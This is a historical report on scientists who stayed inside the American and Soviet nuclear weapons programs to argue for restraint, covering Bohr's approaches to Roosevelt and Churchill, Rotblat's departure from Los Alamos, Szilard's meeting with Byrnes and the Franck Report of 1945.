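# Scientists who stayed inside nuclear weapons programs to argue for restraint

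## The weapons, the programs and the choices open to a scientist inside

From 1944 on, some of the scientists who built American and Soviet nuclear weapons also tried to limit them while keeping their posts and their access to secrets. In the summer of 1945, scientists at the Chicago laboratory of the American bomb project wrote a report and, at the physicist Leo Szilard's urging, signed a petition about the use of the bomb on Japan. In 1949, a committee of government advisers led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, recommended against building the hydrogen bomb. Andrei Sakharov spent two decades in the Soviet weapons program and pressed his government to limit testing before he became a dissident. Several American advisers worked for a test ban from the late 1950s until American testing ended in the 1990s. People in and around artificial intelligence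 companies have recently argued over what this record means for them.

In this report, an insider is a scientist who works in or officially advises a weapons program and has access to its secrets. Restraint means delaying a weapon, placing it under agreed limits, or not building, testing or using it. Insiders who want restraint are in an awkward position, because the work that persuades others to listen to them also improves the weapon.

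### Fission and fusion

A fission weapon gets its energy by splitting heavy nuclei. When a neutron strikes a nucleus of uranium-235, the nucleus breaks into two roughly equal pieces that together weigh slightly less than the original, and the missing mass becomes energy. The split also releases neutrons, usually two, which can split more nuclei in a chain reaction. The Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010) recounts that the hard part was obtaining the material. Uranium-235 makes up one part in 140 of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest, so engineers had to separate it by tiny differences in weight. They then needed a critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction. Plutonium, which reactors make from uranium, can also fuel a bomb. A designer cannot make such a bomb much more powerful by adding fuel, because every part must stay below the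 critical mass until firing, and the explosion then scatters the metal and stops the reaction.

A thermonuclear weapon, or hydrogen bomb, draws much of its energy from the fusion of light nuclei, chiefly forms of hydrogen. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989), a history of the American decision to build the hydrogen bomb, gives the temperature needed to fuse deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as hundreds of millions of degrees. Only a fission bomb could supply that heat, so a fission bomb was used to ignite the larger weapon. Deuterium has no critical mass, so any quantity of it stays inert until something ignites it. It cost cents per gram, while fissionable material cost hundreds of dollars per gram.

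A hydrogen bomb has no upper limit on its power. The General Advisory Committee (1949) told the US government that once designers had solved the problem of ignition, they could keep adding deuterium and the energy would grow in proportion. A bomb delivered by air would be limited by what the aircraft could carry, but the committee still put its explosive effect at some hundreds of times that of existing fission bombs, with damage over hundreds of square miles. A bomb brought by ship or submarine would not have that limit. Scientists in the 1940s called this weapon the Super. The designs that eventually worked differ from the one the committee had in mind, but their power can be increased in much the same way. It is usually given in megatons. A megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT, about 65 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. In 1961 the Soviet Union tested a 50-megaton bomb, half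 the power its designers had planned.

Figures that the historian David Holloway gave in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) show what this did to the arsenals. The American stockpile came to about 70 megatons in 1953 and thousands of megatons four years later. According to a study he described from Sarov, the Soviet counterpart of Los Alamos, the American arsenal of 1953 could not have won a war against the Soviet Union, but the arsenal of 1957 could have turned the country into a radioactive desert. The prospect of such a leap explains much of the difference in how scientists argued about the two bombs. Galison and Bernstein found that virtually no scientists challenged the development of the fission bomb before Germany's defeat, whereas by 1949 the mere possibility of the hydrogen bomb had set many prominent scientists arguing about its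 ethics.

### Who decided and who advised

The US Army ran the American program, the Manhattan Project, until the end of 1946, and General Leslie Groves commanded it from September 1942. A Top Policy Group set broad policy. *The Manhattan Project* lists its members as Vice President Henry Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, Army Chief of Staff George Marshall, and two science administrators, Vannevar Bush and James Conant. Bush had hoped that this arrangement would give scientists better access to decisions, but it gave access only to him and Conant. A laboratory physicist had to go through them or a laboratory director, or find a way around Groves.

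Scientists inside the project also had no one outside it to appeal to. Congressional leaders had agreed to secret budgets without oversight, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Security and Secrecy* (2014). Secrecy let the project's leaders make decisions "with little regard for normal peacetime political considerations," according to *The Manhattan Project*.

Congress then put civilians in charge. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), whose five commissioners the President appointed and could remove. The AEC took over the laboratories, the plants and the bombs at the start of 1947. The act also created the General Advisory Committee (GAC), which later reported on the Super. Its nine members, also civilians appointed by the President, chose their own chairman and met at least four times a year for $50 a day.

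The GAC had no power to make decisions. Read strictly, its subject was "scientific and technical matters relating to materials, production, and research and development," which does not include whether a weapon should exist. The armed forces had a stronger position, because if their liaison committee objected to an AEC action, it could appeal to the Secretaries of War and Navy, and either of them could take the matter to the President. Congress gave the scientists no such right of appeal. It also reserved the largest choices for the President, who had to consent at least once a year to any production of bombs. The commissioners acknowledged the limits of their authority in a November 1949 memorandum to President Truman, printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*. They wrote that the question of the Super "cannot, of course, be finally resolved within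 the Commission" and referred him to the GAC's advice in an appendix.

Stalin set up the Soviet program in its lasting form two weeks after Hiroshima. The Soviet State Defense Committee (1945), which he chaired, issued an edict on 20 August 1945 that placed all the work under a Special Committee of nine. Lavrentii Beria, who also oversaw the police apparatus, chaired the Special Committee. Two of its members were physicists, Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, and Pyotr Kapitsa. Eight of the eleven members of the Technical Council below it were scientists, but the council only examined technical questions at a preliminary stage. A new directorate ran the laboratories and plants, and anything that needed a government decision went to Stalin. No other organization or person could demand information about the work without special permission. After Stalin's death in 1953, the program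 passed to a ministry with the cover name Medium Machine Building, and the weapons laboratory remained a closed town.

Leading Soviet scientists were formally closer to the center than most of their American colleagues, but they worked under Beria, who did not trust them. Each nuclear plant had a secret police officer, titled Beria's representative, who acted as a kind of deputy director. Beria once asked a physicist how he could know that the warm metal in front of him was really plutonium. By 1951 the project employed more than 600,000 people, including miners and construction workers. Holloway found no sign before 1955 of a moral debate like the one American scientists had held over the hydrogen bomb.

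### What an insider could know, and whom an insider could tell

A security clearance is official permission to see secret information, and nobody can work in or advise a weapons program without one. In the Manhattan Project, clearance followed a Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) inquiry that could last weeks. Every worker signed a pledge of silence and wore a badge showing their level of access. Groves limited people to the information their own tasks required and forbade them to discuss it with anyone except designated supervisors. They needed his permission to travel between sites. At Los Alamos, censors read all the mail. Oppenheimer won an exception to the limits on discussion there for weekly scientific meetings, arguing that the technical problems demanded them, but the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History stresses that this openness did not extend outside the laboratory.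 Many employees elsewhere learned what they had been making when they heard about Hiroshima on the radio.

These rules kept a scientist with doubts from learning the facts needed to argue for restraint, such as the state of the war or the plans for using the bomb. They also made it hard to find out who else had doubts.

After the war Congress wrote atomic secrecy into permanent law by creating a category called restricted data. It covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material and using that material for power, except what the Atomic Energy Commission chose to release. Anyone who disclosed restricted data intending to injure the United States could be sentenced to death or life imprisonment if a jury recommended it. The penalty could be ten years in prison if the person only had reason to believe that the data would harm the country or help a foreign one.

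A physicist could tell a newspaper that the hydrogen bomb was immoral, because an opinion was not restricted data. Explaining why could be harder, since the reasons often depended on restricted data. The GAC faced this problem in 1949, when it had to ask the government to declassify enough about the Super for a public statement to make sense.

A scientist who only expressed opinions was unlikely to go to prison but could much more easily lose a clearance. The law required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to weigh an FBI report on a person's "character, associations, and loyalty," and the AEC could refuse access without proving any crime. It withdrew Oppenheimer's clearance in 1954, after hearings in which his opposition to the hydrogen bomb counted against him. According to some accounts that Galison and Bernstein cite, Conant may have lost the presidency of the National Academy of Sciences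 because he also opposed the hydrogen bomb.

Soviet secrecy went further and applied even inside the laboratories. Kurchatov had reports from spies in the American project and could not tell most of his colleagues where his information came from. Many of them assumed that a second Soviet group was working on the same problems. Informers wrote letters against Yulii Khariton, the scientific head of the weapons laboratory. Scientists' usefulness protected them. When the physicist Lev Altshuler defended genetics against the official doctrine, a party commission came to investigate, and Khariton asked Beria to let him stay. Beria asked whether Khariton really needed him. Khariton said yes, and, according to Holloway, the authorities left Altshuler alone.

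### The choices

Some scientists refused to join weapons projects. Sakharov turned down the Soviet fission project a couple of times before his superiors drew him into work on the hydrogen bomb, and in the United States some physicists refused to work on the Super after Truman announced it in 1950. Holloway judges that scientists could decline even under Stalin, though giving their reasons in public was dangerous.

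A scientist already inside could leave quietly. This ends their own part in the weapon, usually with few personal consequences, but the people in charge learn nothing from it, and a colleague may take over the work. Kapitsa came close to doing this. He wrote to Stalin in late 1945 that Beria was like a conductor who could wave the baton but could not read the score, and he withdrew from the Special Committee. His complaint was about management, and it reached only Stalin and perhaps Beria, since Kapitsa asked Stalin to show him the letter.

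A scientist who leaves the program and speaks publicly gains an audience but no longer learns what is happening inside. Secrecy laws still limit what the scientist can say, and officials can answer that the critic's knowledge is out of date.

Most insiders stayed and kept silent, at least about policy. They did not always agree with it, and someone like Khariton could use a secure position to shield a colleague, but the weapons program still got the full benefit of their work.

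Most of the scientists in this history stayed and argued through official channels. A scientist who does this keeps access to information and to officials who may act on the argument. Kurchatov and several colleagues took this course in March 1954, when they warned the Soviet leadership in a memorandum that a nuclear war could end all life on earth. But the public never learns of the argument, so officials can ignore it without consequence. Advisers also have a reason to soften each memorandum so that they will be invited to write the next one.

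Staying in the program while speaking out publicly is the least stable of these choices, because the authorities can end it at any time. Soviet authorities removed Sakharov from secret work after his essay on peaceful coexistence and intellectual freedom appeared in the *New York Times* in 1968, though he remained free for another twelve years.

### How to tell whether it worked

The clearest test of a scientist's argument for restraint is whether it changed a decision. Few political arguments win outright, so it also matters whether the argument delayed or narrowed a decision. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, for instance, banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but left them legal underground.

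An argument also had to reach the person who decided. In both countries this was usually one man at the top, and a paper could stall with any of several officials before it got to him. The evidence of what such men heard can be poor. At the Potsdam conference in July 1945, Truman told Stalin that the United States had a weapon of unusual destructive force. Truman remembered Stalin saying he hoped the Americans would use it against Japan, the British foreign secretary remembered Stalin saying thank you, and Stalin's interpreter remembered only a nod.

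An attempt at restraint that failed in its aim may still have produced something useful, such as an advisory body that a later president listened to, or a reputation that made a later protest hard to ignore. An assessment has to weigh such gains against what the scientist's work added to the weapon in the meantime. Both can appear in a single document. The General Advisory Committee opposed the Super and, in the same report, urged more effort on atomic weapons for battlefield use.

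Each of these judgments depends on what would have happened had the person or government acted otherwise. Suppose a designer stays in order to have influence and solves a problem. If a colleague would have solved it a month later, staying advanced the program by only a month, but it may have advanced the program by years if nobody else had the idea. Nobody can rerun the program without that designer to find out. It is just as hard to tell whether staying did any good, since a government that held back may have had other reasons to do so.

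Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, wanted Western leaders to approach Stalin about the bomb during the war, so that both sides might treat it as a common danger. The historian David Holloway shared Bohr's view when he began his book on the Soviet bomb, but he had abandoned it by the time he finished, convinced that Stalin would have wanted his own bomb whatever anyone told him. Holloway still thinks that speaking frankly to Stalin about the bomb at Potsdam might have eased some of the hostility that followed, though he concedes that Stalin would probably have taken it as a threat.

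The scientists' own positions also changed, so even a single insider's aims depend on the date. Enrico Fermi, who built the first reactor, favored work on the Super in 1944, opposed it in late 1945, favored it again from early 1947 and opposed it in October 1949. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, the physicist Herbert York concluded that the advisers who opposed the Super in October 1949, and whom Truman overruled, had been basically correct. To reach that conclusion, he had to work out how the arms race would have gone if the United States had held back. Galison and Bernstein called this exercise interesting but did not pursue it.

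## Bohr, Rotblat and Szilard before Germany's defeat, 1944 to May 1945

Fear of a German bomb brought many physicists into the British and American projects. In 1939 Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt that a bomb might be possible, and Roosevelt organized the research that grew into the Manhattan Project. Einstein later regretted the letter. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour* quotes him as saying that he would never have lifted a finger if he had known the Germans would fail to build a bomb.

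Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who moved to the University of Liverpool in 1939, thought of an atomic bomb early that year and tried to put the idea aside. In *Joseph Rotblat's Interview* (1989), he told the historian Martin Sherwin that he agonized for months and made up his mind only after Germany quickly conquered Poland. He reasoned that an Allied bomb would deter Hitler from using a German one.

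That reason applied only as long as a German bomb seemed likely. According to the Federation of American Scientists (1994), British atomic scientists learned as early as the summer of 1943 that Germany would not get a bomb, but they seem to have made little effort to tell their American colleagues, who did not believe what they did hear. Firmer evidence came from Alsos, an Allied intelligence mission that investigated German nuclear research in Europe. Stan Norris, a biographer of General Groves, discusses Groves's reaction in a comment on the historian Alex Wellerstein's article *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)* (2012). Norris writes that Groves became convinced at the end of November or the start of December 1944 that Germany would not get a bomb, and that he tried to limit the spread of the news so that the scientists would keep working.

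The news changed little for the men running the project. They had discussed a target as early as May 1943, and most favored a Japanese fleet, partly because the Japanese would be less likely than the Germans to learn from a bomb that failed to explode. On 27 March 1945, Groves and the undersecretary of war agreed that Germany's defeat would end the race but "would not remove the necessity for going ahead," according to Groves's note of the conversation, quoted in *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (Byers, 2002). Few people at Los Alamos questioned this. Many years later, the physicist Richard Feynman said ruefully that in the rush to finish he had forgotten to think about why he had joined.

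### Bohr's approach to Roosevelt and Churchill

Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943, learned about the bomb in England, and went on to Los Alamos as an adviser. He expected the alliance with the Soviet Union to break down after the war and an arms race to follow. His *Open Letter to the United Nations* (1950) includes long extracts from the memoranda in which he had tried to persuade Roosevelt to act before that happened.

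Bohr argued that any American lead would be temporary, because researchers kept finding easier ways to produce the explosive material. He thought lasting safety required international control, which would mean countries opening their industry and even their military preparations to one another. No government would agree to that without a guarantee of its own security. In his view, the only way to find out whether the Soviets were sincere was to ask what concessions they would make.

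Bohr thought the Americans should raise the subject while the countries were still allies and before the bomb was finished. If they waited until rival programs were well advanced, he warned in March 1945, the approach might look like "an attempt at coercion." He also did not think a first conversation had to give away technical secrets. The allies could ask one another what each would do if the physics, already known in outline, led to a weapon.

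Bohr took this case to national leaders through friends, chiefly Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of the British project, and Felix Frankfurter, a US Supreme Court justice. Oppenheimer later told the story in lectures that The New York Review of Books published in shortened form. Frankfurter spoke to Roosevelt early in 1944, and Roosevelt sent an encouraging message to London with Bohr. There Bohr received a letter from the physicist Pyotr Kapitsa inviting him to work in the Soviet Union. He sent a friendly refusal and concluded that the Soviets were interested in practical nuclear problems.

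Bohr's meeting with Churchill that spring went badly. Churchill and his scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, bickered, and Bohr could hardly speak. He followed up with a letter on 22 May, *Bohr Letter to Churchill* (1944), but Oppenheimer knew of no reply. Roosevelt talked with Bohr at length in late August, and Bohr came away greatly encouraged.

Less than a month later, Roosevelt and Churchill met at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, and initialed a short secret note on "Tube Alloys," the British code name for the bomb project. In the first clause, as given in the Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), they rejected "the suggestion that the world should be informed" with a view to international control, and left open using the bomb against Japan "after mature consideration." In the second they agreed to keep developing the bomb together after Japan's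 defeat, and in the third they ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities. So few people saw the note that after Roosevelt's death the responsible American officials had no authenticated copy, and Stimson had to ask the British for one. Churchill sent it in July 1945 with a covering letter, *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*.

Oppenheimer believed that the two leaders had rejected a proposal Bohr never made, to tell the world about the bomb. Bohr wanted Roosevelt, or someone with his authority, to talk privately to Stalin, with a public announcement only after they had reached an understanding.

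A memo by the science administrator Vannevar Bush supports Oppenheimer's reading. *Bush's Memo of Conference* (1944) describes his meeting with Roosevelt and Cherwell at the White House on 22 September. Bush believed that Bohr favored immediate disclosure, using the bomb as a threat against Germany, and postwar control by the British and Americans. The last was nearly the opposite of Bohr's plan. Bohr was notoriously hard to follow, and Churchill, at least, had hardly let him speak.

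Using Frankfurter as a go-between also hurt Bohr. Frankfurter had no official role in the project, and Roosevelt wanted to know how Frankfurter had heard of it and whether Bohr could be trusted. Bush and Cherwell both defended Bohr. Bush wrote in a *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944) that he and Groves agreed the next day that there was little danger of Bohr being indiscreet about the more secret matters. The suspicion faded, but by Oppenheimer's account it had already ended Bohr's communication with Roosevelt. Bohr also wanted to see Secretary of War Stimson but never managed to.

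A clearer presentation might not have saved the plan. Churchill opposed any approach to the Soviets, and Roosevelt wanted to stay close to Churchill. David Holloway's doubt that Stalin would have given up a bomb of his own applies here too. But a private question to Stalin would have required much less than the inspection system Bohr hoped would follow, and Roosevelt and Churchill never considered it as a smaller step.

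Bohr kept to the rules throughout. Byers recounts that when Einstein suggested the two of them inform leading scientists in other countries, Bohr refused because of wartime security. He wrote to Roosevelt again in March 1945, but Roosevelt died on 12 April, and Oppenheimer did not know whether the president had read the memorandum. Bush then passed Bohr's papers to Stimson, who soon afterwards set up the Interim Committee to advise him on the use of the bomb and on postwar atomic policy. The papers may have influenced that decision, though Bush was by then making much the same argument to Stimson himself.

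### The same argument from Bush and Conant

Bush and his colleague James Conant had reached a similar view from inside the leadership. They told Stimson on 19 September 1944 that a free country could not keep the secret for long and would have to release selected information. At the White House three days later, Bush realized that Roosevelt was thinking of a permanent partnership with Britain. He thought this might badly damage relations with the Soviet Union, but did not say so, because Cherwell was in the room.

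Bush was franker with Stimson on 25 September, in a conversation he recorded in a second *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944). He said that an Anglo-American attempt to keep the bomb and police the world with it might drive the Soviets to build their own in secret and could lead to a clash in perhaps twenty years. He argued that full scientific exchange among all countries would make a secret race less likely. Stimson agreed that the possibility of international control needed study, but he doubted that anyone could hold Roosevelt's attention long enough to examine it thoroughly. Bush offered to draft a short paper with Conant, and Stimson accepted gratefully.

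The two men finished their paper at the end of the month. According to a Department of Energy history published by OSTI, the department's scientific information office, Bush and Conant estimated that the Soviets could build a bomb in three or four years. They proposed that all countries exchange scientific information freely under an international body with unimpeded access to laboratories, plants and military facilities everywhere. Their plan was at least as ambitious as Bohr's, and the President consulted and trusted them. Yet neither Bush nor Stimson ever forwarded the paper to Roosevelt. Bohr had met with the President but been misunderstood. Bush could have explained the idea clearly, but he waited for a better moment, and Roosevelt died before one came.

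### Rotblat's departure

Rotblat arrived at Los Alamos early in 1944 with James Chadwick's British team. He had refused to give up his Polish citizenship, but Groves let him join anyway. He explained why he left in a 1985 essay, "Leaving the Bomb Project," reprinted as *Rotblat Account*.

In March 1944, at dinner in the Chadwicks' house, Groves remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. This shocked Rotblat, who felt it was a betrayal of an ally whose soldiers were dying by the thousands every day fighting Germany. Bohr, who came to Rotblat's room in the mornings to hear the BBC news, then talked to him about the arms race he foresaw. Rotblat could also see how much effort the bomb required even from the Americans, which made a German success seem unlikely. Late that year he learned that Germany had abandoned its project. "The whole purpose of my being in Los Alamos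 ceased to be," he wrote, and he asked to leave.

The security officers responded with a thick file that accused Rotblat of being a spy. According to the file, he planned to return to England, fly to Soviet-held Poland, parachute in and hand over the secrets of the bomb. He had in fact been meeting someone in Santa Fe, with Chadwick's permission but against the security rules. The file included dates and details that he could easily disprove. The intelligence chief conceded that it was worthless but still insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. Rotblat and Chadwick agreed on the cover story that he was worried about his wife in Poland, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

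Rotblat later asked himself why others had stayed. The most common reason he heard was curiosity about whether their calculations were right, and these scientists thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly, and put off any action until peace came. A third group agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat judged that these three groups together were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide how their work would be used. His account rests on his memory of conversations before and after he left, and he was not a neutral witness.

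### How well the account holds up

Historians find Groves's remark believable, with reservations. Rotblat did not vouch for the exact words, and his versions differ on an important point. In 1985 he recalled Groves describing the Soviets as the real purpose of the bomb, but in the 1989 interview he recalled Groves describing them as one of its purposes. Groves did visit Los Alamos twice in March 1944. He also testified in 1954 that from about two weeks after taking charge he had regarded Russia as the enemy and had run the project on that basis. Wellerstein finds the remark plausible but a little "too perfect." Barton Bernstein, who co-wrote the hydrogen bomb history discussed earlier, has questioned Rotblat's memory. Andrew Brown, Rotblat's biographer, has suggested that Groves may have been testing Rotblat's loyalty. Bernstein would neither dismiss nor adopt that idea.

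The remark cannot have been decisive, because Rotblat stayed for about nine more months. The news about Germany better explains why he left, and it is the reason he gave himself. In the interview he dated the news to a visit by Chadwick in October 1944, before Alsos had firm proof. Sherwin doubted the date, but Rotblat was sure of it.

Wellerstein reported from a 2012 meeting that Brown has also argued that the British pushed Rotblat out. French scientists in the British part of the project wanted to visit their former chief in Paris, Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a known Communist, which caused a row between Washington and London. In Brown's account, it therefore suited Chadwick to remove anyone who was not British. Rotblat, however, remembered Chadwick trying to dissuade him from leaving because it would cause trouble with the Americans. The French dispute surfaced in December, so if Rotblat had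 the October date right, it may have hastened a departure he had already requested.

Rotblat warned in his essay that he was leaving out personal elements and that they were not unimportant. His claim that a box with all his documents disappeared on the train to New York looks doubtful, because many of his papers from Los Alamos are now in an archive in Cambridge. Brown (2025), in *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, calls the circumstances of Rotblat's departure "far more complicated" than the essay suggests, "but no less noble."

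John Holdren, a physicist who worked with Rotblat in the disarmament movement, states in *Retrospective* that Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once a German bomb had been ruled out. No other case is known. But Rotblat left under a false explanation and did not tell the full story in print for forty years, so a second person who did the same could easily have gone unnoticed. Other physicists also objected. Max Born and Lise Meitner refused to have anything to do with the bomb, as Marnham notes in *Shadow of the Bomb*, a review of Brown's biography.

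### What leaving achieved

At the time, Rotblat's departure changed almost nothing. Los Alamos lost one experimental physicist, and his colleagues gave him a farewell party without learning why he was going. In the March 1945 conversation, three months after Rotblat left, the undersecretary asked Groves whether anyone was flinching from using the bomb, and Groves answered that he had heard no rumors of it.

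Rotblat also kept some ties to weapons work. Chadwick wanted him back in Liverpool partly to organize the nuclear data that British scientists were bringing home from the Manhattan Project. Brown points out that for some years Rotblat also taught nuclear physics to people he knew would join the British atomic program.

Rotblat turned against the bomb publicly after Hiroshima, and in 1950 he took a post in medical physics at a London hospital. His best-known technical contribution to the debate came after an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954 showered a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive dust. A Japanese scientist gave him an analysis of the dust, and from it he worked out that most of the bomb's energy came from fission, which meant far more fallout than the public had been led to expect. He published the finding despite official opposition, which an insider with a clearance could not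 easily have done. Brown stresses that Rotblat used no inside knowledge.

The philosopher Bertrand Russell met Rotblat through a BBC program about the hydrogen bomb. They worked together on the Russell-Einstein Manifesto of 1955, in which eminent scientists warned about nuclear war. They also worked together on the Pugwash Conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War starting in 1957. British officials at first regarded Pugwash as close to a Communist front, but by the early 1960s they thought it respectable and useful. Rotblat and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

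Rotblat's later influence was only loosely connected to his decision to leave in 1944. His reasons for leaving were not public until 1985, so they could not have given him much authority when Pugwash began. At its meetings he met former colleagues who had stayed at Los Alamos to the end and now shared his worries. It helped him more that he knew the physics, no longer depended on a weapons program for his living, and kept at the work for half a century.

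### Szilard and Byrnes

Szilard stayed in the program, working at the Metallurgical Laboratory (Met Lab) in Chicago, which had built the first reactor. By 1944 its scientists had largely solved their main problems and had more time than those at Los Alamos to think about what would follow the war.

In March 1945 Szilard wrote a memorandum for Roosevelt. He argued that the government was thinking about the bomb mostly in terms of the current war, while its effects in later years would matter far more and might leave the United States worse off. He warned that an enemy would not need aircraft, because it could smuggle bombs in along the long American coastline, carry them by truck into the major cities and set them off later. Szilard wanted Roosevelt to weigh such dangers alongside the immediate military advantage and to seek international control.

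Einstein wrote to Roosevelt asking him to see Szilard, but the letter was still unopened on Roosevelt's desk when the President died. Szilard also showed the memorandum to Arthur Compton, who ran the Met Lab. He expected a reprimand for going outside the proper channels, but Compton hoped the memorandum would reach the President. Szilard recalled that he had been back in his office for no more than five minutes when a colleague knocked to say that Roosevelt had died. His account is quoted under Langosco's *Linkpost* (2022), a forum post about a Bismarck Analysis study of these failures.

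Szilard knew many people who knew Roosevelt but hardly anyone close to Truman. He tried to get an appointment with the new President through an acquaintance with connections in Kansas City, but got one instead with James Byrnes, whom Truman was about to make secretary of state. He went to see Byrnes in May with the chemist Harold Urey and Walter Bartky, another scientist from the project.

By Szilard's account, which Byers quotes, Byrnes was worried about Soviet control of Poland, Romania and Hungary and thought that possessing the bomb would make the Russians "more manageable." Szilard instead expected an arms race that would expose American cities to attack. Bush and Conant estimated that the Soviets could build a bomb in three or four years, which would make any American leverage brief, but most American leaders expected the monopoly to last longer. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb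 in August 1949, a little over four years after the meeting.

Byrnes refused to pass the memorandum to Truman, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016). On the way out, Szilard told his companions that the world would be better off if he had been born in America and become secretary of state, and Byrnes had been born in Hungary and become a physicist. Byrnes also sat on the Interim Committee, which was about to advise on how to use the bomb.

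## The Franck Report and the Scientific Panel's answer, June 1945

The Interim Committee met on 31 May and 1 June 1945, soon after Szilard's meeting with Byrnes, and agreed to recommend that the United States use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Its preferred target was a vital war plant with many workers and with their houses close around it, according to records published by the National Security Archive (2005). The four physicists of the Scientific Panel, Oppenheimer, Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton, attended the first day.

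Compton briefed the Met Lab staff on 2 June, but it is unclear how much he told them. Atomic Archive's *The Franck Report and Its Critics* describes a briefing on the committee's findings, but Byers thinks Compton told senior staff about the committee without revealing that it would recommend immediate use. The Franck Report, finished on 11 June, supports Byers because it treats the question as still open, although the committee had settled it ten days earlier.

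### Why the dissent came from Chicago

The Chicago scientists had finished most of their work and had time to think while Los Alamos was still racing to assemble the bomb. The arms control analyst Michael Krepon argued in Arms Control Wonk's *The Franck Report* (2011) that they also had the distance for second thoughts. Younger scientists held seminars on the bomb's future, although the Army had ordered them to meet only in twos and threes. One of them, John Simpson, later recalled that he hadn't known his seniors were discussing the same questions, because security rules kept the two groups apart.

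James Franck, who headed the chemistry division, had worked on a new weapon before, in Germany's poison gas program during the First World War. He served first at the front and then in Berlin, where he tested gas masks on himself. In 1933 he publicly resigned his professorship to protest the Nazi law that dismissed Jews from government posts. His grandson, the physicist Frank von Hippel, recounts in *James Franck* (2010) that Franck set a condition when Compton recruited him for the Met Lab. If no other country had built the bomb by the time the American one was ready, Franck must be allowed to present his views on its use to someone at the highest level of government.

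Franck and Szilard were both refugees from Nazi Europe, and Byers suggests that Europeans may have trusted governments less than Americans did. This can only be part of the explanation, because Fermi was also a refugee and he joined in the answer that rejected the report. Los Alamos also had many refugees, and Byers points out that many Americans shared the Franck group's views.

### The argument of the report

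Eugene Rabinowitch drafted the report for a committee of seven, which Franck chaired and which included Szilard and the chemist Glenn Seaborg. Rabinowitch later credited Franck and Szilard with the report's emphasis on not using the bomb in Japan.

*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) started from the claim that the United States could not keep the bomb to itself for more than a few years. The basic physics was common knowledge, Soviet scientists had understood its implications by 1940, and the project's scientists would scatter to universities after the war. The United States could not monopolize the world's uranium either, since a country as large as the Soviet Union very probably had its own.

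The Franck Report argued that a larger arsenal would not make Americans safe. A rival who feared being outgunned might be tempted to strike first, perhaps with hidden bombs of the kind Szilard had described in March. The United States was especially exposed because so much of its industry and population was in a few large cities. Without an international agreement, the only defense the committee could think of was to scatter people and factories so widely that no 500 square miles would be worth attacking. The committee admitted this would be staggeringly difficult.

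The Franck Report argued that every country, including the Soviet Union, would want an agreement on nuclear weapons, and that only mistrust stood in the way. How the world first learned of the bomb therefore mattered a great deal. If the United States dropped it on Japan without warning, other countries would find it hard to trust American proposals to abolish it. The report suggested exploding a bomb in a desert or on a barren island in front of representatives of all the United Nations, as the wartime allies called themselves. The United States could then say that it had not used the weapon and would give it up if others joined in supervising it. Supervision might mean rationing uranium ore or tracking every pound mined. Either would need real inspection, because no country could stake its existence on other countries' signatures.

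The Franck Report argued that if no agreement was possible, even a demonstration might be a mistake. It would start the arms race, whereas silence would leave other countries unsure whether a bomb could work at all. According to the report, the United States was close to making bomb fuel from thorium and the common form of uranium, which could give it a substantial stockpile in five or six years, so it would gain by postponing the race until then. This argument for a longer American lead fits awkwardly with the appeal to trust, but it meant that the case against a surprise attack did not depend on what the reader thought of the Soviets.

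The Franck Report says very little about the people the bomb would kill. It called the weapon indiscriminate and compared it to poison gas, which the United States had stockpiled but not used, but it presented the case for delay as holding "quite independently of any humanitarian considerations." It also left open the possibility of bombing Japan after a demonstration, if the United Nations and the American public approved, and perhaps after an ultimatum to surrender or evacuate the target. *False Dissenters* (*American Diplomacy*, 2001) says Compton started the myth that the report opposed any atomic attack.

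### How its forecasts turned out

The Franck Report predicted that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet test of August 1949 came slightly later than that, though the Soviets had help from spies, which the report does not discuss. The report also said that other countries could draw even in eight or ten years, but the Soviet arsenal took decades to match the American one in size.

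The Franck Report badly underestimated the weapon. It expected a bomb equal to 20,000 tons of TNT in ten years, but the Nagasaki bomb, dropped less than two months later, yielded about 21,000 tons. The secrecy rules that kept the Chicago scientists from knowing what Los Alamos was doing may explain the mistake. The report also doubted that the first bombs would break Japan's will to resist. Japan surrendered nine days after Hiroshima, but historians still dispute whether the bombs or the Soviet attack on Japanese-held Manchuria mattered more.

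The Franck Report predicted that using the bomb would cause widespread revulsion abroad and perhaps at home. In the United States, most people came to credit the bomb with ending the war, and open criticism came mainly from church groups and a few commentators. The report also gave little weight to the threat of retaliation as protection against attack. The United States relied heavily on that threat, never dispersed its cities, and has not suffered a nuclear attack.

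Nobody can test the Franck Report's central forecast that a surprise attack would ruin the chance of an agreement. An arms race followed, but one might also have followed a demonstration. In *Why the United States Did Not Demonstrate the Bomb's Power*, Yoshida and von Hippel (2016) are sympathetic to the report but suspect that Stalin's paranoia would have defeated an offer of international control.

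### Who read it

Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June to give it to Stimson. According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017), an aide falsely told him that Stimson was out of town. Franck had to leave the report with an assistant and did not get the hearing he had asked for when he joined the project.

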